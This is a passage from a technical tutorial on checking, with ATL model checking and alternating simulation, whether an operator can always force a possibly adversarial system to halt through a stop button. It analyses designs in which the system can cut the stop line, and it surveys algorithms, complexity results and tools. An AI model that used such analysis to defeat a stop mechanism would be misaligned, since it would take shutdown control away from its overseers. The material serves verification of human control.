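When the F loop adds a state, it has found a joint move that leads from that state into the current set. If the checker records these moves, they form a winning strategy that depends only on the current state. In designs A and C, the recorded move for run is *press*. The round in which the loop adds a state also gives the largest number of steps the coalition may need from there.

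The checker has to record a state's move when the state joins the set, rather than look for one afterwards. In design C, waiting in run also keeps the game inside the final set {run, halted}, but the system may never halt if the operator always waits. For G, any move that keeps the game inside the final set works.

A failed check also shows how the design fails. In design A, the checker removed run because of the moves (wait, cut), which begin the failing play. The operator is not pressing the button when the line goes down, so a faster or stronger button would not help. The designer can either stop the game from reaching cut, as the fail-safe line of design C does, or give the operator a way to win from there.

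Suppose the designer chooses the latter and makes a cut line reconnect by itself after one step, so that the only successor of cut is run. In design A, run joins the set in round 1 and cut joins in round 2, so the set contains every state and the halt claim is true, though the operator may need two steps to force a halt. The same repair does not make the claim true in design B, where run never joins the set, so cut cannot join either.

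Explaining a failure can take more than one play. To show that ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is false in the state run of design B, the checker must find a reply to each operator move. Here one reply, *cut*, works against both. In other games, such as rock-paper-scissors, the right reply may depend on the operator's move. Laroussinie and colleagues found that earlier published algorithms for compactly described games were wrong because they relied on the assumption that if *A* cannot force φ, the other players can force the opposite.

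### What the check costs

A program that followed the loops literally would re-examine the whole model in every round. To reach the linear bound for ATL, Alur and colleagues first convert the game into a turn-based game between two sides. The conversion adds a node for each joint move of the coalition, with an edge to every state that the other players' replies can produce. In design A, the node for *press* in state run has one edge, to halted, and the node for *wait* has edges to run and cut. A program then counts, for each of these nodes, the edges that do not yet lead into the winning set. When a count reaches zero, the program adds the state where that move is available to the set, so it has to process each edge only once.

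"Linear" here means linear in the size of a model that lists every state and transition, and that list can be very long. Each transition is a combination of the players' moves, so with 20 players who each have two moves, a single state has about a million transitions. The number of states is also usually exponential in the size of the system's description. A program with 30 Boolean variables can have more than a billion states, though its source code may fit on a page.

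A checker could work on the short description directly, but Pre would then be hard to compute. For CTL, deciding whether some next state is in the set is a satisfiability problem, which is in NP. For ATL, the checker must decide whether the coalition has a choice that works for every reply. Alur and colleagues note that this may require polynomial space, or even nondeterministic exponential time, with just two players.

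Laroussinie and colleagues studied an intermediate case, in which the model lists its states but gives the transitions as Boolean formulas. They proved that ATL model checking is then Δ₃ᵖ-complete. Problems in this class can be solved in polynomial time by a program that can repeatedly call a solver for questions of the form "is there a choice that works for every reply?"

If the states are given compactly as well, the cost rises further. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, recall an earlier result for a compact language similar to the input language of the model checker Mocha. Checking ATL on such descriptions is complete for exponential time, so no algorithm can be polynomial in the size of the description. Even coalition logic, which has only the operator X, is complete for polynomial space. He and colleagues warn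 that the usual figures can substantially underestimate what a practical tool faces. (Their own theorems concern players with limited information.)

*Symbolic* checkers often avoid the worst case. They represent a set of states by a Boolean expression, usually stored as a binary decision diagram, a compressed graph of the expression. If a model has a Boolean variable for the valve, the expression "the valve is closed" covers half the model's states, however many other variables there are. The loops for F and G stay the same but operate on expressions instead of lists. This works well when the sets have short expressions, but nobody can guarantee in advance that they will.

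For ATL\*, the checker first translates the goal into an automaton that reads a run and tracks progress towards the goal. It then solves a game on the model combined with the automaton. The translation causes the doubly exponential bound. The halt claim is in plain ATL, so checking it avoids this bound.

### Fair schedulers

In the stop-button game, both players move at every step. Many programs instead run on a shared processor, where a scheduler decides which one runs next. Alur and colleagues model the scheduler as another player that picks one of the others at each step. The picked player alone determines the next state.

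In this version of the game, ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is false in the run state of all three designs. The scheduler is outside the coalition, so it can pick the system at every turn, and the system can keep working without the operator ever getting to move.

Few engineers would accept that as a fault in the stop button. The usual remedy is a *fairness constraint*, which excludes runs in which some player, from some point on, never gets a turn. The claim then becomes true in design C, because either the system cuts the line, which halts the machine, or the operator eventually gets a turn and presses. It remains false in designs A and B, because the system may get the first turn, cut the line and stay in cut. A and B are now identical, since they differ only in what happens when a press and a cut coincide, which is impossible when players take turns. Modelling a simultaneous system this way therefore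 hides the race between the press and the cut.

A fairness constraint can be weak or strong. *Weak* fairness forbids a player from ignoring an option that is continuously available from some point on. *Strong* fairness also forbids ignoring an option that is available again and again with interruptions. The two are equivalent for a scheduler, because it can pick any player at every step. For other players, the result of the check can depend on which one is assumed. In the earlier railway example, strong fairness lets the train through the gate. A weakly fair controller can keep it out forever by denying each request, because each denial sends the train back to a state where there is no request to grant.

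Fairness also makes the check require more computation. For a fair scheduler, the checker extends the model with a counter that goes through the players in order, advancing when the current player moves, and marks each completed cycle. It then looks for the states from which the opponents can avoid a halt and still complete infinitely many cycles. It finds them with two nested loops. The outer loop starts with all states as candidates. The inner loop builds up the set of states from which the opponents can complete the next cycle without a halt and end in a candidate state, and the outer loop removes the candidates that are not in that set, repeating until none are removed. The operator can force a halt from every state outside the final set.

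| Assumption | Worst-case time for an ATL formula of length ℓ |
|---|---|
| None | *m* · ℓ |
| Fair scheduler | *n* · *m* · *k*² · ℓ |
| Weak fairness, *w* constraints | *m*² · *w*³ · ℓ |
| Strong fairness, *w* constraints | *m* to a power proportional to *w*, times ℓ |

Here *n* is the number of states, *m* the number of transitions and *k* the number of players. The bounds omit constant factors. For a model with a million states, assuming a fair scheduler multiplies the worst-case bound by at least a million. With strong fairness, the problem is PSPACE-complete unless the number of constraints is bounded.

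An assumption about a scheduler is easier to justify than one about the AI system, since an engineer can inspect the scheduler's code or replace it. But the assumption sets no time limit, so a scheduler could satisfy it and still make the operator wait for a year.

### Current tools and what they can handle

*ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents the first model checker built specifically for ATL\*. One of its benchmarks is a counter that several agents control. The formula checked has the same form as ours, ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩F counter_max, which means "*A* can force the counter to its maximum". On a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory, the version of the checker that lists states individually needed more than 27 hours for nearly 500,000 states. The symbolic version handled more than 3 million states in less than an hour and a half.

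These figures are for runs that end after a fixed number of steps, so "eventually" means "before the run ends". The halt claim concerns unlimited runs, on which ATL\*AS was often slower by several orders of magnitude. For unlimited runs, the researchers compared ATL\*AS with MCMAS-SL[1G], an older checker for One-Goal Strategy Logic, on a problem in which processes compete for a shared resource. MCMAS-SL[1G] was faster with two processes, but with six processes and 257 states it took almost 17 hours, while ATL\*AS took 21 seconds. The researchers attribute the difference to ATL\*AS's smaller automata, newer method of solving the resulting games and simpler logic.

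They also measured how formula length affects running time on a model of about 1,000 states, using a formula that required a coalition to reach a series of counter values in order. Running time grew steadily up to 11 values and exponentially from 12. At 19, every program they used to build the automaton ran out of resources. An engineer who writes long ATL\* requirements may therefore run out of resources even on a small model.

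Their most realistic test involves five servers, two automated defenders and an attacker. The checker handled versions with more than a million states in less than an hour. The researchers also used it to find the smallest budget with which the defenders could guarantee that a server did not stay compromised. This was between 10 and 14 units, depending on the defenders' rule for judging what was suspicious. A designer could search in the same way for the stop mechanism that needs the fewest resources to satisfy the halt claim.

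*CGAAL* (Carlsen, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2023) describes a checker for plain ATL that starts from the initial state and explores only what it needs for an answer. In design C it would never have to consider the state cut. It can also output a strategy for some formulas. CGAAL was often ten to a thousand times faster than PRISM-games, although Carlsen and colleagues note that the comparison is not entirely fair because PRISM-games is designed for games with chance.

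*VITAMIN* (2024) describes a modular framework in which the user chooses a type of model and a logic, such as ATL or Strategy Logic, and the software selects a suitable checking method. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026), Aruta, Malvone and colleagues combine this framework with a language model to look for strategies simple enough for people to follow. They use NatATL, a variant of ATL in which a strategy is an ordered list of rules, such as "if the machine is running, press; otherwise, wait", and the formula limits the total length of the rules' conditions. This limit suits a stop button because operators need a procedure they can learn.

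The difficulty is that the number of possible rule lists grows exponentially with the permitted length. In Aruta and colleagues' method, a language model proposes a list and VITAMIN checks it. If the check fails, the language model gets an explanation and may try again. An ordinary ATL check adds almost no time and identifies cases where no strategy exists, simple or otherwise.

The outcome was correct in 92% of 1,411 test cases. The method accepts a strategy only after VITAMIN has verified it, so the errors do not affect the guarantee. But when the language model finds no strategy, a simple one may still exist. In the researchers' comparison, the older tool NatSTV, which searches exhaustively, timed out at 14 states, while the new method handled 50 states and a coalition of 11 agents in about 200 seconds. On models of 6 states, NatSTV took under a second and the new method about 70 seconds.

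| Tool | Task | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL\*AS, listing states | force a counter to its maximum, limited runs | nearly 500,000 | over 27 hours |
| ATL\*AS, symbolic | force a counter to its maximum, limited runs | over 3 million | under 1.5 hours |
| ATL\*AS, symbolic | attack on five servers, limited runs | over 1 million | under 1 hour |
| ATL\*AS, symbolic | six competing processes, unlimited runs | 257 | 21 seconds |
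| MCMAS-SL[1G] | six competing processes, unlimited runs | 257 | almost 17 hours |
| NatSTV | find a simple strategy | 12 | about 5 minutes |
| VITAMIN with a language model | find a simple strategy | 50 | about 200 seconds |

The rows are not a ranking, since the tasks differ in difficulty and the logics differ in cost.

### The distance to real software

Three million states is about what 22 on-off switches can produce. One kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits, so it has 2 to the power 8,192 possible contents. Many of these may be unreachable or irrelevant to the stop button, but a checker cannot exclude them until someone describes the system in a way that leaves them out.

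Faster computers will not close the gap. In the counter benchmark, the running time of symbolic ATL\*AS grew roughly with the square of the number of states. At that rate, a model with ten times as many states as the largest one tested would take about six days to check and would have only three or four more switches.

For AI agents the gap is even wider, because much of their behaviour comes from a neural network whose states nobody can usefully list. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety in agents built on language models. They found no approach that combined sound and complete checking with scalability, while also translating the requirements faithfully and keeping the agent useful.

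To prove the halt claim for a real system, an engineer has to check a much smaller model, in which one state stands for many states of the system. The proof is useful only if an operator who can force a halt in the model can also force one in the real system.

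## Alternating simulation: the definition and how to test for it

An operator who can force a halt in a small model can also force one in a more detailed model if every useful move in the small model has a counterpart at least as good in the detailed one. *Alternating simulation* expresses this idea as a condition on pairs of states, which a program can check. It extends ordinary simulation, an older relation that compares what two systems can do but ignores who decides what they do.

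### Ordinary simulation

Robin Milner introduced simulation between programs in 1971. A simulation relates states of one model to states of another. If it relates *w* to *w′*, they must have the same labels, and for every step from *w* to a state *v* there must be a step from *w′* to a state *v′*, with *v* related to *v′*. The second model *simulates* the first if their initial states are related. It can then match any run of the first model step by step, even if the run is infinite.

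Engineers use simulation to compare an implementation with a specification. If the specification simulates the implementation, the implementation *refines* the specification, meaning it does nothing the specification rules out. Simulation can be checked in polynomial time, as Chatterjee, Chaubal and Kamath (2012) point out in *Faster Algorithms for Alternating Refinement Relations*. Checking whether the specification allows every complete run of the implementation is PSPACE-complete.

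Designs A and B have the same graph of possible steps, so relating each state of A to the state with the same name in B gives a simulation in both directions. Simulation therefore cannot distinguish the two designs, and neither can CTL.

A design that has lost its stop button can also pass this test. If we delete *press* from design A, the operator can only wait. The new machine takes only steps that design A allows, so it refines design A.

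### Refining some components and not others

Alur, Henzinger, Kupferman and Vardi designed their relation for systems with several components. In *Alternating refinement relations* (1998), they asked whether an implementation refines a set *A* of components "without constraining the components not in A". If *A* contains only the system, the implementation may leave out some of the system's options, but it must not constrain the operator. Design A without *press* fails this test because its operator can no longer respond to *work* with a halt.

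### The definition

We fix a coalition *A* and call the remaining players "the others". Let δ and δ′ be the transition functions of the first and second models. A relation *S* between their states is an *alternating simulation for A* if every pair (*w*, *w′*) in *S* meets two conditions:

1. The states *w* and *w′* have the same labels.
2. For every move *a* of *A* at *w*, there is a move *a′* of *A* at *w′* such that, for every reply *b′* of the others at *w′*, there is a reply *b* of the others at *w* for which the next states are again in *S*.

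In symbols, the second condition is

∀*a* ∃*a′* ∀*b′* ∃*b*: (δ(*w*, *a*, *b*), δ′(*w′*, *a′*, *b′*)) ∈ *S*.

Each quantifier has its own job:

- **∀*a*:** A strategy for the first model may call for any of *A*'s moves, so each of them needs a counterpart.
- **∃*a′*:** One counterpart is enough. It may have a different name from *a*, and several moves may share it.
- **∀*b′*:** The counterpart has to work whatever the others do in the second model.
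- **∃*b*:** Whatever state results, the others could already have produced a related state in the first model, in reply to *a*. Without this condition, *A* could end up in a situation that its strategy for the first model never had to handle.

*Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement* (Janssen, Vaandrager and Tretmans, 2019) describes the four choices as a game between two players, here called the challenger and the matcher. The challenger picks *a*, the matcher picks *a′*, the challenger picks *b′* and the matcher picks *b*. The game then continues from the two new states, and the matcher wins if it can always answer the challenger.

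For calculations by hand, it helps to list the states each move can lead to, over all replies. The move *a′* is a counterpart of *a* if every state on the list of *a′* is related to some state on the list of *a*. Some states on the list of *a* may have no related state on the list of *a′*, which is why *Characterising Probabilistic Alternating Simulation for Concurrent Games* (2019), a paper mainly about games with chance, describes *a′* as enforcing "a more restrictive set" than *a*.

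Whatever *A* can force in the first model, it can also force in the second, because it can play *a′* wherever its strategy for the first model calls for *a*. To certify a stop button, we take the abstract model as the first, the concrete model as the second and the operator as *A*. If the models were swapped, passing the test would show only that the operator has at least as much power in the abstract model as in the concrete one, which doesn't establish that the operator can halt the concrete system.

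Ordinary simulation is the special case in which *A* contains all the players. No other players are left to reply, so the condition requires only that every step of the first model have a counterpart in the second. If *A* is empty, every step of the second model needs a counterpart in the first instead.

### Testing the three designs

With "halted" as the only label, everything depends on where the operator's moves in the state run can lead:

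| Operator's move in run | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | run or cut | run or cut | run or halted |
| press | halted | halted or cut | halted |

In the state cut, either move can lead to run or cut, and in halted the game stays where it is.

We first check whether design A simulates design B for the operator, which makes B the first model. Relating each state to the one with the same name works. Waiting has the same possible results in both designs, and pressing in A leads only to halted, which is also a possible result of pressing in B. So the operator can force in A anything they can force in B.

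For the opposite direction, we take A as the first model. We start with all the pairs whose labels agree, writing A's state first: (run, run), (run, cut), (cut, run), (cut, cut) and (halted, halted). Then we remove every pair that fails the second condition.

In the first round, the pairs (run, run) and (run, cut) fail because of *press*. In A, *press* leads only to halted, so its counterpart in B must also lead only to halted. But from run in B, waiting can lead to run or cut and pressing can lead to cut, and from cut in B, no move leads to halted. The other three pairs survive. For (cut, run), for example, the operator of B can wait, which leads to run or cut, and the system in A can reply by staying in cut, which is still paired with both run and cut.

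The second round removes nothing, so the process ends. The initial pair (run, run) has been removed, so B does not simulate A for the operator. The pair was removed because the operator of B cannot match *press* in A, since the system can respond with *cut*.

The result reverses when the coalition is the system. Design B simulates A for the system, since the move *cut* can lead to the state cut or halted in A but only to cut in B. A does not simulate B for the system, because no system move in A prevents a halt when the operator presses.

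A move's counterpart can be a different action, as designs A and C show. Waiting in C can lead to run or halted, while waiting in A can lead to run or cut, yet A simulates C for the operator. The counterpart of waiting in C is pressing in A, which leads only to halted, a result the system in C could have produced by cutting the line. C does not simulate A for the operator, because waiting in A guarantees that the machine is still running at the next step and no move in C guarantees this.

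Yet the halt claim is true in C and false in A, because it also involves the empty coalition, in its outer ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩. A simulates C for the empty coalition too, but only through a relation that pairs run in C with cut in A. That pair fails the test for the operator, who can force a halt from run in C but not from cut in A. So each coalition has a relation that passes its test, but no single relation passes both tests. *CEGAR for Qualitative Analysis of Probabilistic Systems* (2014) describes a similar gap between ordinary simulation and alternating simulation for one player, and closes it with a *combined simulation* that imposes both sets of requirements at each step. Carrying over the halt claim likewise requires one relation that passes the tests for both of its coalitions.

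### Computing the relation

The union of two alternating simulations for the same coalition is also an alternating simulation, so there is always a largest one. The algorithm from 1998 finds it the way we just did by hand. It starts with all the equally labelled pairs and removes pairs that fail until every remaining pair passes. A model checker uses the same kind of shrinking loop for G.

Suppose that each model has *n* states and *m* transitions, counting one transition for each state and combination of moves. Each pass of the test examines at most *n*² pairs and tries every combination of the four moves for each pair, which makes at most *m*² combinations in all. Every pass but the last removes a pair, so there are at most about *n*² passes. The running time is therefore at most proportional to (*n* · *m*)².

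Chatterjee and colleagues reduced this to *m*² by explicitly building the game between the challenger and the matcher. After the challenger picks *a*, the game records only the set of states to which *a* can lead, so two moves with the same possible results count as one. The challenger wins if the game reaches a pair of states with different labels. A program can solve such a game in time proportional to its size, and the relation consists of the pairs from which the matcher can keep playing forever.

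Their second algorithm also takes time *m*², but it keeps two tables instead of storing the game. One table holds pairs of states, and the other holds pairs of sets of possible next states. The algorithm removes entries from both, using counters to record how many possible counterparts each entry has left, so that a removal in one table triggers the right removals in the other. This reduces memory use by at least a factor equal to the number of joint moves the other players have in the second model. With 19 other players who each have two moves, that factor is more than 500,000.

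| Method | Time, up to a constant factor | With 1,000 states and 4,000 transitions per model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing pairs (1998) | (*n* · *m*)² | 16 trillion |
| Solving the game (2012) | *m*² | 16 million |
| Pruning two tables (2012) | *m*², with less memory | 16 million |

Even the faster methods take more computation than checking one ATL formula on the concrete model, which takes time proportional to *m*. If the concrete model is too large to check, it is also too large for these algorithms. They are more useful for comparing two designs of moderate size, or for shrinking a model that the engineer will use repeatedly. In *A Simpler Alternative*, Gleizer, Madnani and Mazo (2022) shrink finite models this way for controller design. They require the original and the reduced model to simulate each other, which is a weaker condition than alternating bisimulation. A controller then exists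 for the reduced model exactly when one exists for the original.

An engineer can avoid the search by supplying the relation. If the engineer has already decided which abstract state represents each concrete state, a program needs to test each pair only once. The running time then grows in proportion to the number of concrete states, provided that the number of moves per state stays bounded.

Fairness assumptions make the comparison harder because, besides matching individual steps, the second model's run must be fair whenever the first model's run is. Chatterjee and colleagues extended alternating simulation to fairness constraints that require a run to visit certain states infinitely often. For ordinary simulation with these constraints, their method takes time *n*³ · *m*, compared with *n*⁶ for the previous method.

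### Replacing one component

Developers often update one part of a system, leave the rest unchanged, and want to know whether what they proved about the old system still holds. Chatterjee and colleagues list checking this among the main uses of alternating simulation. If the new component refines the old one without constraining its surroundings, it can replace the old one without affecting the correctness of the whole system.

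Some updates can be checked without computation. If an update only removes system moves or adds operator moves, relating each state to itself gives an alternating simulation for the operator from the old model to the new one. The operator still has every old move, and the system has no new replies to those moves. Adding *inspect* to design A is an update of this kind.

For other updates, the choice of coalition matters. With simultaneous moves, an update can take away the operator's power to force a halt and still pass the test we get by applying the 1998 question to the changed component. That test checks whether the new system refines the old one without constraining the operator.

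Suppose that in the old machine the operator alone decides whether to halt. In the new one, the operator and the system each pick heads or tails at the same moment, and the machine halts if the picks match. The relation for the system, from new to old, holds because whichever side the system picks, one pick by the operator halts the machine and the other keeps it running, just as the operator could choose either result before. But the last quantifier, ∃*b*, allows the operator's pick to depend on the system's, which the operator cannot see in time and now has to guess.

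The right test is therefore the operator's, from the old model to the new. It correctly fails here because none of the operator's picks guarantees a halt. In turn-based games the two tests always agree, since only one side chooses at a time.

"Refining" has another meaning in this field. *Refining and Delegating Strategic Ability in ATL* (Guelev, 2014) adds an operator to the logic that splits one player's powers among several sub-agents. One of its formulas describes a player whose power to unlock something can become a separate "key" that another player may receive. Alternating simulation concerns whether a power is preserved when the model changes, rather than who holds it.

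### Interface automata

In 2001, Luca de Alfaro and Henzinger adapted alternating simulation to *interface automata*, which describe how a software component interacts with its environment. Every transition is either an input, which the environment chooses, or an output, which the component chooses. A component may refuse an input in some states, and its interface assumes that the environment will not send that input there.

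In the version that Janssen and colleagues give, a first automaton refines a second if they have a relation between their states under which:

- the first can produce only outputs that the second can produce;
- the first accepts every input that the second accepts;
- after any of these outputs or inputs, each state that the first can reach is related to one that the second can reach.

One of their examples is a coffee machine that has a button and a lever and serves only coffee. It refines a machine that has only the button and may serve coffee or tea. A customer who knows only about the button and is prepared for either drink will have no trouble if the first machine replaces the second.

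Henzinger states in the lecture slides *Interface-based Design 4* that if two interfaces are compatible and each team builds a component that refines its own interface, the components are compatible and together refine the combination of the interfaces. The teams therefore don't need to see each other's work.

However, compatibility can depend on an assumption about the environment. One of Henzinger's components tries up to twice to send a message and then reports "ok" or "fail". Its user accepts "ok" but has no way to handle "fail". The two still count as compatible because they work together in some environment, namely one where the second attempt never fails. The combined interface therefore doesn't accept a second failure. If the message were a stop command, someone would have to show that the second attempt never fails on the real network.

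Interface refinement poses a more direct problem for stop buttons, because an interface automaton lists the outputs that a component *may* produce without requiring it to produce any. A replacement that accepts *press* and then does nothing has fewer outputs than the original, which reports "halted", so it passes as a refinement. Theories of software testing deal with this by treating silence as an output. Janssen and colleagues add this output to every state where the component can produce no other. The silent replacement then fails, because the original is never silent at that point. *Modal I/O Automata for Interface and Product Line Theories*, by Larsen, Nyman and Wąsowski, relates the same definition to modal transition systems, which distinguish the steps a component may take from those it must offer.

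The relation can also be too strict. Consider a coffee machine that chooses between coffee and tea after the customer has pressed the button, and another that chooses as the button is pressed. A customer sees the same behaviour from both, yet the first does not refine the second, because no single state of the second allows both drinks. Janssen and colleagues conclude that no reasonable test from outside could detect what alternating simulation detects, and they recommend a weaker relation for comparing components. The two relations agree if the specification is deterministic, meaning that each input or output leads to only one state, so an engineer who writes it that way avoids rejecting a good replacement for this reason. *Interface simulation distances*, by Cerny, Chmelík and colleagues, relaxes the relation less drastically by counting mismatches instead of rejecting the component at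 the first one.

All these checks compare one model with another. According to Henzinger, checking whether one interface refines another takes quadratic time, but checking whether code conforms to an interface is undecidable, so no program can do it in every case. Tools can still succeed in many cases. His example is BLAST, a model checker for C that could handle programs of more than 100,000 lines in 2004. It starts from a coarse abstraction of the code and adds detail when a counterexample turns out not to be real.

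## Which ability claims carry over from one model to another

An alternating simulation for the operator guarantees that the operator can force in the concrete model whatever they can force in the abstract one. This is not enough to carry over the claim that the operator can always force a halt, because that claim also covers states the game may reach while the operator does nothing useful, and the simulation guarantees nothing about those states.

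### The preservation theorem

For a coalition *A*, a *positive A-formula* is an ATL\* formula in which ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩ is the only coalition operator and every "not" stands directly before a proposition. Both ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted and ⟨⟨op⟩⟩G(¬halted ∧ ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted) are positive op-formulas. The formula ¬⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is not, because its "not" stands before an ability claim. We can still use "and", "or" and all the temporal operators, with G as a basic operator. (Its usual definition, "not eventually not", would put a "not" in a forbidden place.)

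The preservation theorem comes from *Alternating refinement relations*:

> If an alternating simulation for *A* relates state *w* of one model to state *w′* of another, every positive *A*-formula true at *w* is also true at *w′*.

For certification, *w* is a state of the abstract model and *w′* a state of the concrete one.

The main step of the proof is to copy a winning strategy. Suppose *A* has a winning strategy *F* at *w*. In the concrete model, *A* plays from *w′* and keeps a record of an imaginary run of the abstract model, which starts at *w*. Each step goes as follows:

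1. *F* gives *A*'s next move *a* in the imaginary run.
2. The current states of the two models are related, so *a* has a counterpart *a′*, and *A* plays *a′* in the concrete model.
3. The other players reply, and the concrete game moves to a state *v′*.
4. By the last part of the definition, the others could have replied to *a* in the abstract model in a way that leads to a state *v* related to *v′*. *A* adds *v* to the imaginary run.

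The new states are again related, so *A* can repeat this step forever. *A* doesn't need to see how the others replied, because it can fix in advance one suitable *v* for each possible *v′*. If the members of *A* agree on these choices beforehand, they all keep the same record without communicating, since they all see the same states. Every concrete run that the copied strategy allows is therefore related, at every position, to a run that *F* allows.

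The rest of the proof works through the formula from the inside out. Related states have the same labels, so they agree on propositions and negated propositions. Formulas that carry over still do so when joined by "and" or "or". For a formula ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩ψ, we copy the winning strategy. Each resulting concrete run has a partner that satisfies ψ, and any part of ψ that is true at a position of the partner is also true at the same position of the concrete run. Since ψ combines these parts without "not", ψ is true on the concrete run too.

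The copied strategy can look quite different from the original. Design A simulates design C for the operator, and waiting in C corresponds to pressing in A. If the operator's strategy in C is to wait once and then press, the copied strategy in A is to press immediately, which halts the machine. In the imaginary run in C, the system cut the line while the operator waited. An operators' manual should therefore describe the copied strategy, not the one that the model checker found on the abstract model.

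If a claim never negates "halted", the relation also doesn't have to match labels exactly. A concrete state must be labeled "halted" if it is related to an abstract state with that label, but the reverse need not hold. An abstract state without the label can therefore represent both halted and unhalted concrete states.

### What a failed test reveals

The converse of the theorem holds for finite models. If every positive *A*-formula that is true at *w* is also true at *w′*, then some alternating simulation for *A* relates the two states. Zhang and Pang (2010), in *On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations*, credit the 1998 paper with both directions and call them the soundness and completeness of the logical characterization.

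To prove the converse, we go back to the algorithm that starts with all equally labelled pairs and removes those that fail. For each pair it removes, we can write down a formula that is true at the first state and false at the second. Suppose the algorithm removes (*w*, *w′*) because the move *a* has no counterpart. Then for each candidate *a′*, the others have a reply that leads to a state *v′* unrelated to every state *v* that *a* can lead to. The labels of *v* and *v′* differ or an earlier round removed the pair, so we already have a formula χ(*v*, *v′*) that is true at *v* and false at *v′*. The formula for the new pair is

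⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩X ⋁ᵥ ⋀ᵥ′ χ(*v*, *v′*).

The formula means that *A* can force a next state which, for at least one *v*, satisfies all of that *v*'s formulas. At *w*, the move *a* guarantees this. At *w′*, each candidate move *a′* can lead to a state *v′* at which, for every *v*, at least one of that *v*'s formulas is false. The construction needs finite models because otherwise the "or" and the "and" might have infinitely many parts.

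The proof uses only the temporal operator X ("next"), which belongs to plain ATL. So if two states differ on some positive ATL\* formula, they also differ on a formula whose only temporal operator is X. *CEGAR for Qualitative Analysis of Probabilistic Systems* states that the largest alternating simulation, the relation that ATL formulas induce and the relation that ATL\* formulas induce are equal.

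When a simulation test fails, a program can therefore report an ability that the coalition has in the first model and lacks in the second. From design A to design B, the operator loses ⟨⟨op⟩⟩X halted, the ability to force a halt in the next step, which is a serious loss. From A to C, the operator loses ⟨⟨op⟩⟩X ¬halted, the ability to keep the machine running for one more step, which a safety engineer may be glad to give up. The claim that the engineer wants to carry over can still hold in the second model when the test fails. For example, C does not simulate A for the operator, but both satisfy ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted in the state run, so the operator can force an eventual halt in either design.

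### Why the halt claim does not carry over

The halt claim, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted, contains two different coalition operators, so it is not a positive *A*-formula for any *A*. An abstract model with two states, run and halted, shows that this matters. The operator's only move is *press*, which always leads from run to halted, and the game then stays there.

Design A simulates this model for the operator. We relate run to run and halted to halted. The only abstract move in run is *press*. Its counterpart in design A is also *press*, which leads only to halted whatever the system does. The theorem then correctly gives ⟨⟨op⟩⟩X halted in design A.

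The halt claim is true in the abstract model because the model's only path goes from the "run" state to the "halted" state, and the operator can force a halt from both. The claim is false in design A because the system can cut the line while the operator waits.

The error comes from leaving *wait* out of the abstract model. Leaving out operator moves is safe for claims about what the operator can force, because the model can then only underestimate the operator. But under ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ the operator is in effect an opponent, so the claim must hold whatever the operator does, including nothing, and the abstract model contains only an operator who presses at once. The weaker claim ⟨⟨op⟩⟩G⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is a positive op-formula and does carry over.

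In *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games*, de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan point out that alternating simulation is unsound for claims that freely nest the powers of different players. They propose three-valued models that preserve every formula.

### One relation that meets both conditions

To carry the halt claim over, we need a relation *R* between abstract and concrete states that relates the two initial states and meets three conditions for every related pair (*w*, *w′*):

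1. The states have the same labels.
2. Every operator move at *w* has a counterpart at *w′*, in the sense of alternating simulation for the operator.
3. For every state *v′* that the concrete game can reach from *w′* in one step, the abstract game can reach some *v* from *w* in one step, with *v* related to *v′*.

The third condition is alternating simulation for the empty coalition. We will call *R* a *combined relation*.

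We now prove that *R* preserves the halt claim. Suppose the claim is true in the initial state of the abstract model, and let *w*₀′, *w*₁′, ..., *w*ₙ′ be a path from the initial concrete state to any reachable concrete state *w*ₙ′. The initial states *w*₀ and *w*₀′ are related. By condition 3, the step from *w*₀′ to *w*₁′ has a matching abstract step from *w*₀ to some *w*₁ related to *w*₁′. Repeating this for each step gives a reachable abstract state *w*ₙ related to *w*ₙ′. Since the halt claim is true in the abstract model, ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is true at *w*ₙ. By conditions 1 and 2, *R* is an alternating simulation for the operator, so by the preservation theorem ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is also true at *w*ₙ′. Since *w*ₙ′ was an arbitrary reachable state, the halt claim is true in the concrete model.

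The same reasoning covers every ATL\* formula in which the only coalition operators are ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ and ⟨⟨op⟩⟩, nested in any way, and "not" appears only directly before propositions. Both parts of the button claim have this form. The first is ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(pressed → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F halted), where the arrow means "not pressed, or ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F halted". The second is ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨op⟩⟩X pressed.

The two-state model fails condition 3 because waiting and working lead from run back to run in design A, and the abstract model has no step from run to a state that isn't halted. The halt claim is false in design A, so design A has no combined relation with this or any other model where the claim is true.

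The method works for a more detailed version of the fail-safe design C, in which a running machine is either idle or busy. While the operator waits, the system chooses which it will be next. Only a busy system can cut the line. A cut halts the machine, and so does a press at any time. The abstract model is design C without its unreachable cut state. We relate the abstract state run to both idle and busy, and halted to halted. The operator's *wait* and *press* have counterparts of the same names in both concrete states. Every concrete step leads to idle, busy or halted, and the abstract game can go from run to run or to halted. All three conditions hold, so the proof on the two-state model also holds for the detailed one.

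#### Two separate relations

We must check conditions 2 and 3 with the same relation. If we use a different relation for each, the proof fails for the earlier designs C and A, with C as the abstract model and A as the concrete one. The relation for the empty coalition matches the path from run to cut in A with a path in C that stays in run, where the operator can force a halt. The proof then needs the operator's relation to include the same pair of states, run in C and cut in A. It does not, because nothing the operator does in cut can match a press in C.

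The problem arises only when one coalition operator is nested inside another. Two claims joined by "and" can each use their own relation, because both concern the initial states. For example, the companion requirement ⟨⟨op, sys⟩⟩G ¬halted, which excludes a machine that can never run, needs an ordinary simulation, in which every abstract step has a concrete counterpart. This simulation can be a different relation from the one that carries over the halt claim.

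#### The combined simulation of 2014

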